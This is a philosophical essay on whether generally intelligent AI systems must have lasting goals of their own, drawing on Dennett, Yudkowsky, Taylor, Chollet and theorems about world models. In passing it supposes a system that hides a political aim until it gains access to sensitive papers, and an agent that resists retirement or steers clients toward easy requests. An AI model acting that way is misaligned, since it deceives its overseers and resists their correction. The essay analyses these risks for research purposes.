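The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, uses this idea to answer a point by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah had observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes. For instance, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever its twitching causes and 0 to everything else. Fernandez agrees, but he compares two programs for predicting the robot. One prints "twitch" repeatedly, while the other models the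 whole world and works out which action best serves that function. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so we have no reason to ascribe a goal to the robot.

We can use the same method to decide whether to ascribe a cross-context goal to a system. Suppose a translation system does 100 jobs, each with eight equally likely outcomes. Listing all the outcomes takes 300 bits. But if the sender and receiver both have the clients' instructions, the short message "it does what the client asks" might predict every outcome. Adding "and it wants a certain party to win" would lengthen the message without improving the predictions.

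Suppose instead that five results depart from the instructions. Listing these exceptions takes about 40 bits, 26 to identify the jobs and 14 to say what happened in each. If all five helped the party, and we could use 25 bits to state a political aim that predicts them, we should attribute that aim to the system, because stating it takes fewer bits than listing the exceptions.

So a system can do well in all 100 jobs without giving an observer reason to ascribe a lasting preference to it. By this standard, the claim is a conjecture about what capable systems do. The test can also miss a real goal. If the translator does impeccable work until she gets access to sensitive papers, the shortest description of her first 100 jobs won't mention politics.

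### Goals in the eye of the observer

Richard Sutton's *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) takes the dependence on observers further. Sutton, a pioneer of methods that train machines by reward, starts from a definition by the computer scientist John McCarthy: "Intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He then asks how one could tell whether a system really has a goal or only seems to. He answers, linking his view to Dennett, that having a goal is a relationship between the system and an observer, not a property of the system alone. The system has a goal for an observer who finds it easier to predict or control by thinking about its outcomes than about its mechanism.

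To a homeowner, a thermostat has the goal of keeping the temperature constant, but to a repairman, who has to think about its parts, it has no goal. Likewise, a weak player does best to treat a chess computer as trying to checkmate her, while its programmer may do better by thinking about how it searches for moves.

On Sutton's reading, McCarthy's definition is goal-relative but requires only ascribed preferences, so it gives little support to the claim that the system has goals of its own. A thermostat could lose its goal just because its owner learned how it works. People who fear that a machine will pursue the same aim in every job are worried about its behavior, and understanding its circuits better would not by itself remove the danger.

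Yudkowsky also says that the criterion depends on the observer's knowledge. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict people by modelling their brains as moving parts, without referring to what they want. Fernandez's comparison of program lengths depends less on the observer, because changing the programming language shifts the result by at most a fixed amount. Its practical drawback is that no general procedure finds the shortest program.

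In the comments on Fernandez's post, Shah objected that this account of goals proves too much if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the laptops had goals, and for someone without technical knowledge this may be the best model available. Shah asked whether they should therefore worry that their laptops will take over the world. Fernandez replied that his definition is meant to cover mice too, and that it would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. He thinks a system is more dangerous when the best model of it as an optimizer has more optimization power.

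The reply works better for the mouse than for the laptop. Someone who expects a mouse to look for food can predict fairly well what it will do in a new maze, but thinking that her laptop hates her probably won't help her predict what it does after the next software update. Shah had earlier drawn a related distinction between ascribing a goal because we know too little to do better and ascribing one because it gives accurate predictions in new situations. He said that an argument for AI risk that rested only on our ignorance would make intelligent agents seek power by definition, which he thought was clearly wrong.

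A discussion of *grokking the intentional stance* reaches a similar view about systems built with current methods. To argue that these systems are dangerous, we would need to know what in their workings makes a goal-based model of them stay accurate in situations far from those already observed. Fernandez expects that the best model of most systems more intelligent than us will be an expected utility maximiser, or something close to it, but he leaves the argument for another post. This expectation is much closer to the claim than his definition is, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

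### Can a machine be intelligent on someone else's behalf?

When Yudkowsky proposed his definition in 2008, one reader asked whether an intelligent system must have preferences of its own. The reader imagined a machine that spends time with a user, works out the user's goals and recommends a nearly optimal course of action. This machine doesn't steer the future towards any target of its own, but the reader would still call it intelligent, in the sense of being good at solving problems.

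One reply is that the machine adviser could be intelligent but would be more intelligent if it were less dependent, since working across more domains means depending less on others. This confuses depending on others for methods with depending on them for aims. A translator who no longer needs a dictionary or a reviser depends less on others for how to do a job, but clients can still decide what she translates. The adviser could become just as independent in its methods and still take its aims from the user.

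In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, define intelligence in terms of predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, the book's online supplement, explains that one can score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits. The score doesn't depend on whether either forecaster wanted rain.

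Steering requires a destination. Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, describes steering as carrying out actions that lead to a chosen outcome, as people do when they follow directions to a place. But someone else can choose the outcome, as when a taxi driver takes passengers where they want to go, even if she would prefer to go somewhere else.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of the book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The accusation would be fair if "steering" meant steering towards a destination of the system's own, but the two-part definition doesn't require this, and the taxi driver satisfies it. It would be equivocation to infer from skill at steering alone that a system has its own destination. Soares argues separately that capable systems will act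 as if they want things, and the merits of that argument don't depend on this definition.

### Intelligence, resources and power

If intelligence is the ability to hit small targets, rich and powerful people may seem very intelligent, because wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. The economist Robin Hanson raised this point in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Another reader imagined the village idiot learning the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then bring about many things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

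Yudkowsky requires intelligent optimization to be efficient, and suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution produced both the bee and the beaver, but only through vast numbers of trials that real organisms had to live out, so he gives it very little credit for intelligence. Muehlhauser adopts the same division for a simpler reason. If two agents can do equally well by their own preferences, the one that needs far fewer resources seems to be optimizing more intelligently.

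For example, if two systems each hit a 20-bit target, one using 10 units of energy and the other using 40, they score 2 bits and 0.5 bits per unit. Both scores still depend on the ordering we used to calculate the 20 bits. Dividing by resources may separate intelligence from wealth, but it doesn't determine whose goals should set that ordering.

Adjusting for resources is also hard to do well. Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, because output depends on many inputs in different ways, and we have to decide which of them count as a system's intelligence. Another reader compared a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader with a phone that thinks like a second grader on a thousandth of the resources. The phone is far more efficient, but most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent.

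*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) raises the worry about power again. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition described power, and that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make other people cooperate. An inventive person can lack power, as Richard Trevithick did when he died in poverty after inventing the high-pressure steam engine.

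Dividing optimization power by resources answers part of this objection. Stalin's army and secret police were resources, and his score falls once we count them. But it isn't clear whether a talent for winning people's loyalty is a resource or a form of intelligence, which is the same difficulty Hanson raised.

Patel's definition also uses the phrase "your goals". If an examiner gave Stalin and Trevithick the same engineering problems, with an hour to solve them and no staff, Stalin's authority would not help him. Intelligence looks most like power when people pursue their own goals with whatever means they have. Judging them on assigned goals under equal conditions distinguishes intelligence from power much better, but tells us less about what they would do with their ability if left alone.

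One commenter replied to Patel that a system a thousand times more capable than people, running as thousands of nearly identical copies and pursuing goals distinct from humanity's, could probably find ways to get what it wanted. This worry about power is reasonable, but the commenter assumes the distinct goals and gives no reason to think that greater ability would produce them.

### A definition that contains the conclusion

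In 2025, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal. Examples are acquiring energy and computing power and staying in operation.

Her reason is that measures based on a fixed reward rate capable agents with other aims as unintelligent. An example is the quick learner in the toy case, which skilfully avoided reward and came last. Taylor's own example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It would be silly to call it unintelligent for making so few staples. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both benefit from harnessing a lot of energy, perhaps even from stars, so she uses the achievements they would share as the measure.

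This solves the problem of the staples, but it makes a similar claim true by definition. Suppose a system handles contracts, chemistry and chess superbly, uses only what it is given for each job and then stops. It doesn't tend to accumulate energy or protect itself, so by Taylor's definition it isn't very intelligent, however good its results. Calling a system highly intelligent in her sense already grants that it tends to gain such things across many environments. Arguing that the system will seek resources *because* it is highly intelligent would therefore beg the question.

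This tendency is still slightly different from a cross-context goal. A system might rent computers to prove a theorem for one client, give them back, and rent others the next week to design a bridge for someone else. It would repeatedly achieve an instrumental goal, but each time to serve a different assigned goal. The difference may not comfort people who mainly worry about machines acquiring resources, since any system that meets the definition already has the tendency they fear.

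Taylor doesn't use her definition to argue for the claim. She calls the definition rough and wants it to help clarify the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. She points out that some goals would make an agent unintelligent by her standard. A very impatient agent would neglect to gather energy, and one that wanted to die as fast as possible would hardly gather anything.

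These consequences suggest that her definition has a version of the fault she set out to correct. An agent might show great ingenuity in finding the quickest way to end its own existence while clever people tried to stop it. Giving this agent a low score because it didn't accumulate energy seems no better than giving the paperclip maximiser a low score because it didn't make staples.

One commenter on Taylor's proposal suggested measuring how broad a range of goals a system can steer towards, wherever the goals come from, including assigned tasks. Taylor thought this was close, but wondered whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world without many paperclips. Perhaps it could if we could separate the part that holds its goal from the rest, and test the rest with other goals. This would give the paperclip maximiser credit for its ability without making the pursuit of resources part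 of the definition of intelligence. But it would work only for systems whose goals can be separated in this way, and Taylor notes that a mouse's brain may not contain an explicit utility function.

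## Does the ability to achieve many goals entail having a lasting one?

One way to credit Taylor's paperclip maximiser with ability was to count how many goals a system can steer towards, wherever they come from. A system that does well on this count will achieve any of a great many goals if someone gives it that goal. With $G$ for the wide range of goals, we can write this as

$$\forall g \in G:\ \text{Given}(g) \rightarrow \text{Achieves}(g)$$

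The claim says that the system has one goal that it pursues in one context $c$ after another:

$$\exists g\ \forall c:\ \text{Pursues}(g, c)$$

The second formula doesn't follow from the first. The first is conditional, so it can be true of a system that nobody has ever given a goal. And even if the system has some goal in every context, it need not have the same goal in all of them, just as everybody has a mother but not the same one. Both points also hold for "many contexts" in place of "every context".

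The translator is a small counterexample. On Monday she pursues only the translation of a contract, and on Tuesday only the translation of a poem, though she would have done either job on either day. The first formula is therefore true of her, and the second is false. One could say that she pursued a combined goal on both days, "the contract on Monday and the poem on Tuesday", but this goal only lists what happened, like a preference fitted to a string of coin flips.

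An argument from the first formula to the second is therefore invalid, but it does not beg the question, because people who reject the claim can accept the argument's premise. The reverse inference also fails, since the agent in the toy case that always went up had a lasting preference but little ability.

### What it is to be able to do something

Definitions that mention an ability to achieve goals rarely explain what an ability is. The account philosophers have discussed most is the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes it as the view that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried.

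On this analysis, having an ability requires only that one would succeed if one tried. A woman asleep on a train can swim, even if she never wants to, because she would swim if she tried. In the same way, a system with no aims until somebody gives it one can have the ability to achieve a million goals, because it would achieve each one if it tried. Its abilities don't show what, if anything, it is trying to do now.

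The encyclopedia also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability until she has a racket, a ball and somewhere to play. The translator between commissions and an idle machine are in the same position. People who call a machine generally intelligent presumably mean that it has many general abilities, and it can have these even when it has nothing to do.

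The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sweets when he had a pathological aversion to them. If he chose to take one he would succeed, but he can't bring himself to choose, so it seems wrong to say that he is able to take one. The conditional can also be false when the ability is present. A good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, though she presumably has the ability to make it.

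Lehrer's example helps with Taylor's question of whether a paperclip maximiser can steer towards a world without many paperclips. Under the conditional analysis, it can, provided it would succeed if it tried. But if its goal is so deeply built in that it could never try, it is like the man with the sweets, and we should probably say that it can't. A rigid lasting goal would then make the system less general, because there would be some goals it couldn't achieve. It could still achieve some goals that differ from its own, since a paperclip maximiser would make staples if it expected to receive paperclips in return.

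The golfer example has led philosophers to loosen the analysis. Romy Jaster proposes that someone has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to, which is close to how an evaluator averages scores. Others treat abilities as dispositions to succeed when one tries, although Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some of the old problems. All these versions keep the intention or attempt as part of the condition. The rival "modal" analysis says that someone can do a thing if she does it in some possible situation of a suitable kind. It need not mention trying, so it gives even less support for inferring what she is trying to do. These disputes affect which systems we should call able, but none of these analyses justifies inferring a lasting goal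 from an ability.

A defender of the claim could object that only agents have abilities, so a machine with the ability to achieve goals must be an agent, and agents have aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does use the word "ability" this way. In its usage, a glass is disposed to break but has no abilities. But the woman asleep on the train is an agent, presumably because she can form aims and act on them. If the defender insists that an agent must also have lasting aims, then a doubter shouldn't grant that the machine has *abilities* just because it does well on tests. The doubter could instead describe the machine's results using the encyclopedia's broader word "power", which covers glasses as well as people, without assuming that it has lasting aims.

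### Policies that take the goal as an input

Engineers build systems that fit the conditional analysis closely. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a goal-conditioned policy has a place in the rule for a goal:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t;\ \psi)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $\psi$ is the goal, and $a_t$ is the next action. The same rule might take a robot to the kitchen when $\psi$ is "reach the kitchen" and to the front door when $\psi$ is "leave the building". Without a value for $\psi$, the rule doesn't specify an action.

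Most of what stays the same from goal to goal is knowledge. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how a system can learn a model of its surroundings once and reuse it for new tasks when the goal or reward changes. A robot that has learned a floor plan doesn't have to relearn it when given the new goal of finding the door. The tutorial treats this separation between learning how the world works and deciding what to do as a step towards more general intelligence.

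Goal-completeness is an account of generality modelled on Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. A system is goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and act effectively towards it. A computer's ability to run every program gives us no reason to think it was built to run one in particular. On this account, a goal-complete system likewise needs no goal of its own.

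"Any goal" includes goals that span many contexts. If someone told a goal-complete system to keep a certain party in power for the next fifty years, it would soften phrases and keep copies as thoroughly as the ambitious translator. A system with this kind of generality could therefore be given a far-reaching aim, which is a good reason to care who gives it instructions, but it doesn't necessarily have such an aim already.

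The notation is not good evidence against the claim, however. Writing $\psi$ as a separate input is a choice, just as Hutter chose to write the pursuit of reward into AIXI, and a trained system's goal might not be so separate from the rest of the system. The notation shows only that competence without a standing goal is a coherent idea.

### What general agents must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much one can prove from a goal-relative definition. The paper assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state $s$ and chooses an action $a$, and the environment then moves to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$.

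Goals in this setting are conditions on what happens. The simplest require something to be true now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of these conditions to be met in order, and the number of conditions in the sequence is the goal's depth. Sequences can be joined with "or". In the paper's example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

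A general agent is then a goal-conditioned policy that does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to depth $n$:

$$P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\, \max_{\pi'} P(\text{success at } \psi \mid \pi')$$

If the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed at some goal 80% of the time, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. The paper stresses that it assumes only competence. It doesn't require the agent to be rational, and its definition doesn't mention what the agent wants or how the agent works inside.

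From this they prove that the agent's policy contains a world model. Someone who can see which action the agent chooses for each goal can estimate every transition probability. If $p$ is the true value of one of these probabilities and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta} \cdot \frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent handles goals of depth 101 and at most about 0.02 if it handles goals of depth 1,001.

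The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal with two options. It can first turn left, and then succeed if the door opens at most six times in ten pushes. Or it can first turn right, and then succeed if the door opens more than six times. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier option. More than six openings has a probability of about 65%, so the best robot turns right. If the observer changes "six" to "seven", the left option becomes likelier, at about 62%, and the best robot turns left.

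An observer who sees the robot switch at this point can work out, without touching the door, that it opens on between 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes give a narrower range. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. The observer recovers a model of the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

This result doesn't beg the question, because the definition of a general agent mentions only success, and it takes a proof to get from success to knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour could emerge without internal models, because the world is its own best model. He could have accepted the definition without giving up that view.

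But this knowledge is of the environment, and the observer has to supply the goals along with the policy. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives the world model from the policy and the goal, so it cannot reveal a goal the observer didn't already know.

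### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is limited even in what it shows about world models. According to the paper, it shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The paper also proves that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without encoding any information about the transition probabilities. So a wide range of goals isn't enough for the result, and the goals must also have several steps.

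The original proof assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half. For agents that don't act at random, he also shows that goals with only two options are enough. But the goals in his proof still refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail. For instance, if every state looked the same, an agent could achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about how the states are connected.

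A more serious difficulty concerns the word "every". *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that choose their action from the current state and the goal alone, without randomness. It proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent of this type will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal. No realistic agent of this type is equally reliable at everything, so the paper tests its knowledge one transition at a time. A robot might know the stiff door very well and be completely wrong about the cellar.

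This weakens the premise more than it weakens the theorem. Richens and colleagues require the agent to be competent at only a small set of $n$ goals for each transition they estimate. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Competence can also require an agent to retain information over time. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must tend to reach the junction with different memories in each, or it would turn the same way in both. Its memory must therefore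 carry information about which building it is in, but its goal is still a separate input.

This definition alone is not enough to prove in the same way that a general agent must have a lasting goal. As Cifuentes notes, whether an agent has satisfied a goal depends only on a finite stretch of its history, so it can do anything afterwards. Suppose two robots behave identically until each job is over. One then stands still, while the other goes to the nearest window and puts up a poster for a political party. They have the same probability of success at every goal, so if one satisfies the definition, the other does too. Yet only the robot that puts up posters has a cross-context goal. A proof that a general agent must have a lasting goal would therefore need a further premise, perhaps about how people train such systems, and so would a proof that this claim is false.

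### The outermost loop

Writers on AI risk often assume more structure than the definition requires. *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* (nostalgebraist, 2022) describes and questions this structure, in which an advanced system has a single final goal that nothing inside the system can change. An "outermost loop" serves this goal by choosing which of the system's skills to use and when. If the system plays chess, the loop decides only that playing would be useful. A separate chess routine explains why the system plays well, because a final goal such as making paperclips contains no information about how to win at chess.

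In Yudkowsky's example of reasoning across domains, a good chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, the prize money rents a car, and someone drives the car to the supermarket for milk. nostalgebraist accepts that a general intelligence could reason like this, but he denies that one such chain of reasoning must direct everything it does. He says he can plan across domains himself without a fixed goal directing all his plans. This is the same gap as the one between the two formulas, but within a single system. The system may be able to use means-end reasoning in every domain without always serving the same end, and even the plan in Yudkowsky's example is finished once somebody has the milk.

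His human example counts strongly against the full picture, but not against the claim. Human goals change, and we often welcome the change, so general ability doesn't require a single fixed goal that controls everything. But a cross-context goal can also change, and it need not control everything. The translator's wish to see her party win, for example, might fade in ten years, and it doesn't affect what she cooks for dinner.

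In an answer to nostalgebraist's question, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that unstable goals tend to become stable in capable systems. He imagines Alice, who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. If human Alice is capable enough, she will try to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, so they don't undo each other's work.

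This argument gives a reason why a lasting goal would emerge, but it assumes that both versions of Alice care about what happens when the other is in control. Assigned goals need not include that concern. If two companies in a lawsuit hire the translator on different days, she can translate both sides' pleadings with equal care, and on Tuesday she has no reason to sabotage Wednesday's work. Bensinger assumes goals that already extend beyond the present context and explains how several of them could become one.

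Another answer is that unstable goals offer only limited comfort, because a mind that kept changing its goals would still pursue most convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering resources. That seems right if each goal is large, but much less plausible if each is to translate one page. A further answer is that timing may matter, since one can coherently expect the first transformative AI systems to have no single final goal and far more advanced ones to have one. Neither expectation follows from the meaning of "generally intelligent".

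### What makes a system take up a goal?

The best reply on behalf of the claim starts from how people test machines. Under the conditional analysis, someone with an ability would succeed if she *tried*, but an evaluator observes whether a system succeeds when someone *gives* it a goal, so something has to turn that goal into an attempt. A system that succeeds at thousands of assigned goals must take up nearly all of them, so it has a standing disposition to do what people ask. This disposition is present in every context and, like the translator's ambition but unlike her habit of writing "vous", it leads to different actions in different jobs. So perhaps "do what I am asked" is a goal that fits the second formula after all.

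One response is that a disposition to take up goals need not itself be a goal. If a system always needed a further goal to take up a goal, it would need another to take up that one, and so on, and it could never start. So at some point it must take up a goal without needing a further one. Similarly, a computer's processor fetches and carries out the next instruction whatever program is running, and we can explain this without supposing that it has the goal of running programs.

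The regress shows only that the disposition might not be a goal. An observer could still find that "it wants to do what it is asked" is the shortest way to predict a system's behaviour across hundreds of jobs. If short descriptions justify ascribing preferences, the observer would have good reason to ascribe this one, and it would be unreasonable to deny that it can count as a cross-context goal. The next question is how much this goal would lead the system to do beyond the tasks themselves.

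The answer depends on how we define the ability. Suppose one translator does each job as the client asks, while another wants as many requests as possible to be fulfilled. Given the same contract, they might produce the same French translation. But the second translator also has reasons to act between jobs. She might seek out easy requests, talk a client out of a difficult one, or resist retiring because nobody could then ask her for anything. Her aim gives her reason to consider how each job affects the others, whereas the first translator's disposition gives her no reason to act before a client asks or after the job is done.

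A system can be disposed to try to fulfill each request it is given without having a preference about the total number of requests fulfilled. The disposition is a set of separate conditionals, one for each request, of the form "if asked to do X, try to do X." Success at assigned requests is evidence for these conditionals, since a system without them would score badly. It gives no comparable support to the preference, because a system can take up every request it receives without caring how many there are.

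This difference also affects how dangerous an agent would be. *AGI safety from first principles* argues that subgoals such as self-preservation and gaining resources lead to dangerous influence-seeking only in agents that pursue them even when the outcomes are extreme, and whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from them. A desire to fulfill as many requests as possible could be large enough. A disposition to do the task at hand has only the scale of that task, so it would be dangerous if somebody assigned a dangerous task.

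Real systems will probably fall somewhere between the two translators. A usable assistant can't obey everyone, so it needs some way to decide whose requests count and what to do when they conflict. Suppose the translator works only for her employer, turns down his rivals and tells him when they approach her. She now has something like loyalty, which persists from job to job and affects each one differently. This is a substantive cross-context goal, which might be useful or harmful depending on the employer. But her loyalty comes from the arrangement she works under. Someone with the same skill could work for anyone who paid and translate just as well.

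## Does defining intelligence as skill acquisition remove the goals?

The definitions considered so far mostly judge a system by what it achieves. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks this is a mistake, for reasons unrelated to whose goals the system achieves. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, experimenters can make a system as skilled as they like, and its performance is then a poor guide to how it would cope with anything new. For example, someone who has memorised French versions of ten thousand standard clauses can translate most contracts, but not a letter of condolence.

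Something similar seems to have happened with Chollet's own tests. ARC-AGI-1, which he released with the paper, and its successor ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule that the test-taker has to work out from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think working on one of these puzzles. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt didn't mention which colours they stood for, but in its reasoning the model correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta. The foundation takes this as a strong sign that the model was trained on plenty of ARC material.

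Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it practised on.

### Ten examples or a thousand

In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

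The scope is the set of tasks $T$ on which we want to compare systems. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level the system must reach, and $\omega_T$ is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. A curriculum $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that curriculum.

The fraction compares the difficulty of the task with what the system had to go on. All three of its terms are relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough:

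- Generalization difficulty, $GD$, is the share of that solution left unexplained by the shortest program that fits the training examples perfectly. If the test only repeats the training, it is 0.
- Priors, $P$, are the share of the solution that the system already contains at the start.
- Experience, $E$, is the total of the relevant information that each training example offers and the system doesn't yet have.

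Suppose two systems learn to turn casual letters into formal ones, and the shortest adequate solution is 100 bits long. Both systems start with 20 of these bits, so $P = 0.2$. Both reach a skill of 0.9, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for each. Every example contains 5 bits that the learner lacks. The fast system learns all 5 each time and needs 10 examples. The slow one learns nothing from 99 of every 100 examples and needs 1,000.

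| System | Examples | Experience | Result when $\omega_T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 50 bits / 100 = 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.64 |
| Slow | 1,000 | 5,000 bits / 100 = 50 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 50.2 ≈ 0.009 |

A test of skill would rank the two systems equal, but by Chollet's measure the fast one is about 70 times better at this task. Examples count only for the new information they contain, so if the fast system read another 990 letters that contained nothing new to it, its experience would still be 0.5. If engineers build more of the solution into a system, that raises $P$, which counts against the system.

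*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The doubt seems right to me. A veteran translator who learns slowly but can already handle any text would rate poorly by that measure, and many people would still call her intelligent.

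### Where the goals are in Chollet's formalism

Chollet's definition doesn't use the word "goals", but the formalism still needs a standard of success. A task presents situations, and a scoring function rates each response and may return feedback. The intelligent system writes a "skill program" to respond on its behalf and revises it during training. During evaluation, the program responds without further help from the system.

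Chollet's setup is like a translator writing a manual for a clerk. She studies some marked samples, writes the manual and leaves, and an examiner then marks the letters the clerk produces by following it. Under Chollet's measure, she would score higher the less she needed to know and see before she could write a good manual. The examiner sets the marking scheme, which is a scoring rule in the sense used throughout, and also the weights $\omega_T$, which reflect which tasks the examiner thinks are worth doing well.

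Chollet speaks informally of the system as having the goal of producing a program that will score well, but says he does not "attempt to model why" the system should pursue it. A translator who writes good manuals for love of the work can get the same result as one who does it for the fee, and so can a machine that runs a procedure for writing programs.

The system also begins each task with a blank internal state, so anything it brings from one task to the next must be part of its fixed design. That design could include a lasting goal, but having one would not in itself raise the score. A goal that matched what a task rewards would give the system part of the solution in advance, so it would count as prior knowledge, just like a built-in vocabulary. A goal that conflicted with the task would tend to lower the skill reached, and one that made no difference to the program or the training would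 not affect the score.

With this definition, the numbered argument from the first section becomes "This system acquires new skills efficiently, so it has goals of its own that last from task to task." The premise no longer contains the word "goals," so nobody can equivocate on it, and the gap between premise and conclusion is obvious. The claim might still be true of efficient learners, but a defender would have to say why.

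### Earlier definitions by learning and adaptation

The psychologist H. Woodrow put learning ahead of performance before Chollet did, calling intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". Legg and Hutter discuss this definition by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but can't yet do as much as the adult, who has had more time to learn.

Legg and Hutter think the disagreement is about time scale. An agent that solves a hard problem at once may only be experienced, and one that solves it eventually may only be persistent, since trying a vast number of solutions can work in the end. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows. Their measure, universal intelligence, reflects this because an agent misses reward while it is still learning. But the formula has no term for prior knowledge, so it wouldn't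 distinguish an agent that learned the rewarding actions almost at once from one that happened to take them from the start.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system in this condition has limited computing power, must respond in real time and must be ready for unexpected information.

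Legg and Hutter reply that adding limited resources to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real system has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also point out that we wouldn't call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

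The two sides therefore disagree about AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence but needs unlimited computation. It isn't intelligent at all by Wang's definition. The reply is weaker against Chollet, because his formula penalizes the use of information rather than computing power or brain size. Legg and Hutter themselves call an agent that learns quickly from past data "data efficient", and say their measure tests for this.

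### Does adaptation bring the goals back?

We can judge how well someone adapts only if we know the goal. A translator who moves to a firm of patent lawyers might adapt by learning the vocabulary or by learning how to look busy. We can't say which counts as adapting well until we know what she is supposed to achieve.

Wang makes this explicit in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, whose working definition of intelligence is the ability of an information system "to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources". The word "its" caused trouble in definitions of optimization power, and it could here too. If it refers to goals that the system itself has and keeps, then calling a system intelligent already assumes much of the claim.

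But the book uses "goal" in a wider sense. Its chapter on self-organization separates original goals, which are imposed on a system, from derivative goals, which the system produces from them. In NARS, Wang's reasoning system, every task a user enters is an original goal. If the task is "translate this contract", NARS might derive the goal of finding out what "escrow" means. Both goals can belong to the system in Wang's sense even if neither lasts after the translation is finished.

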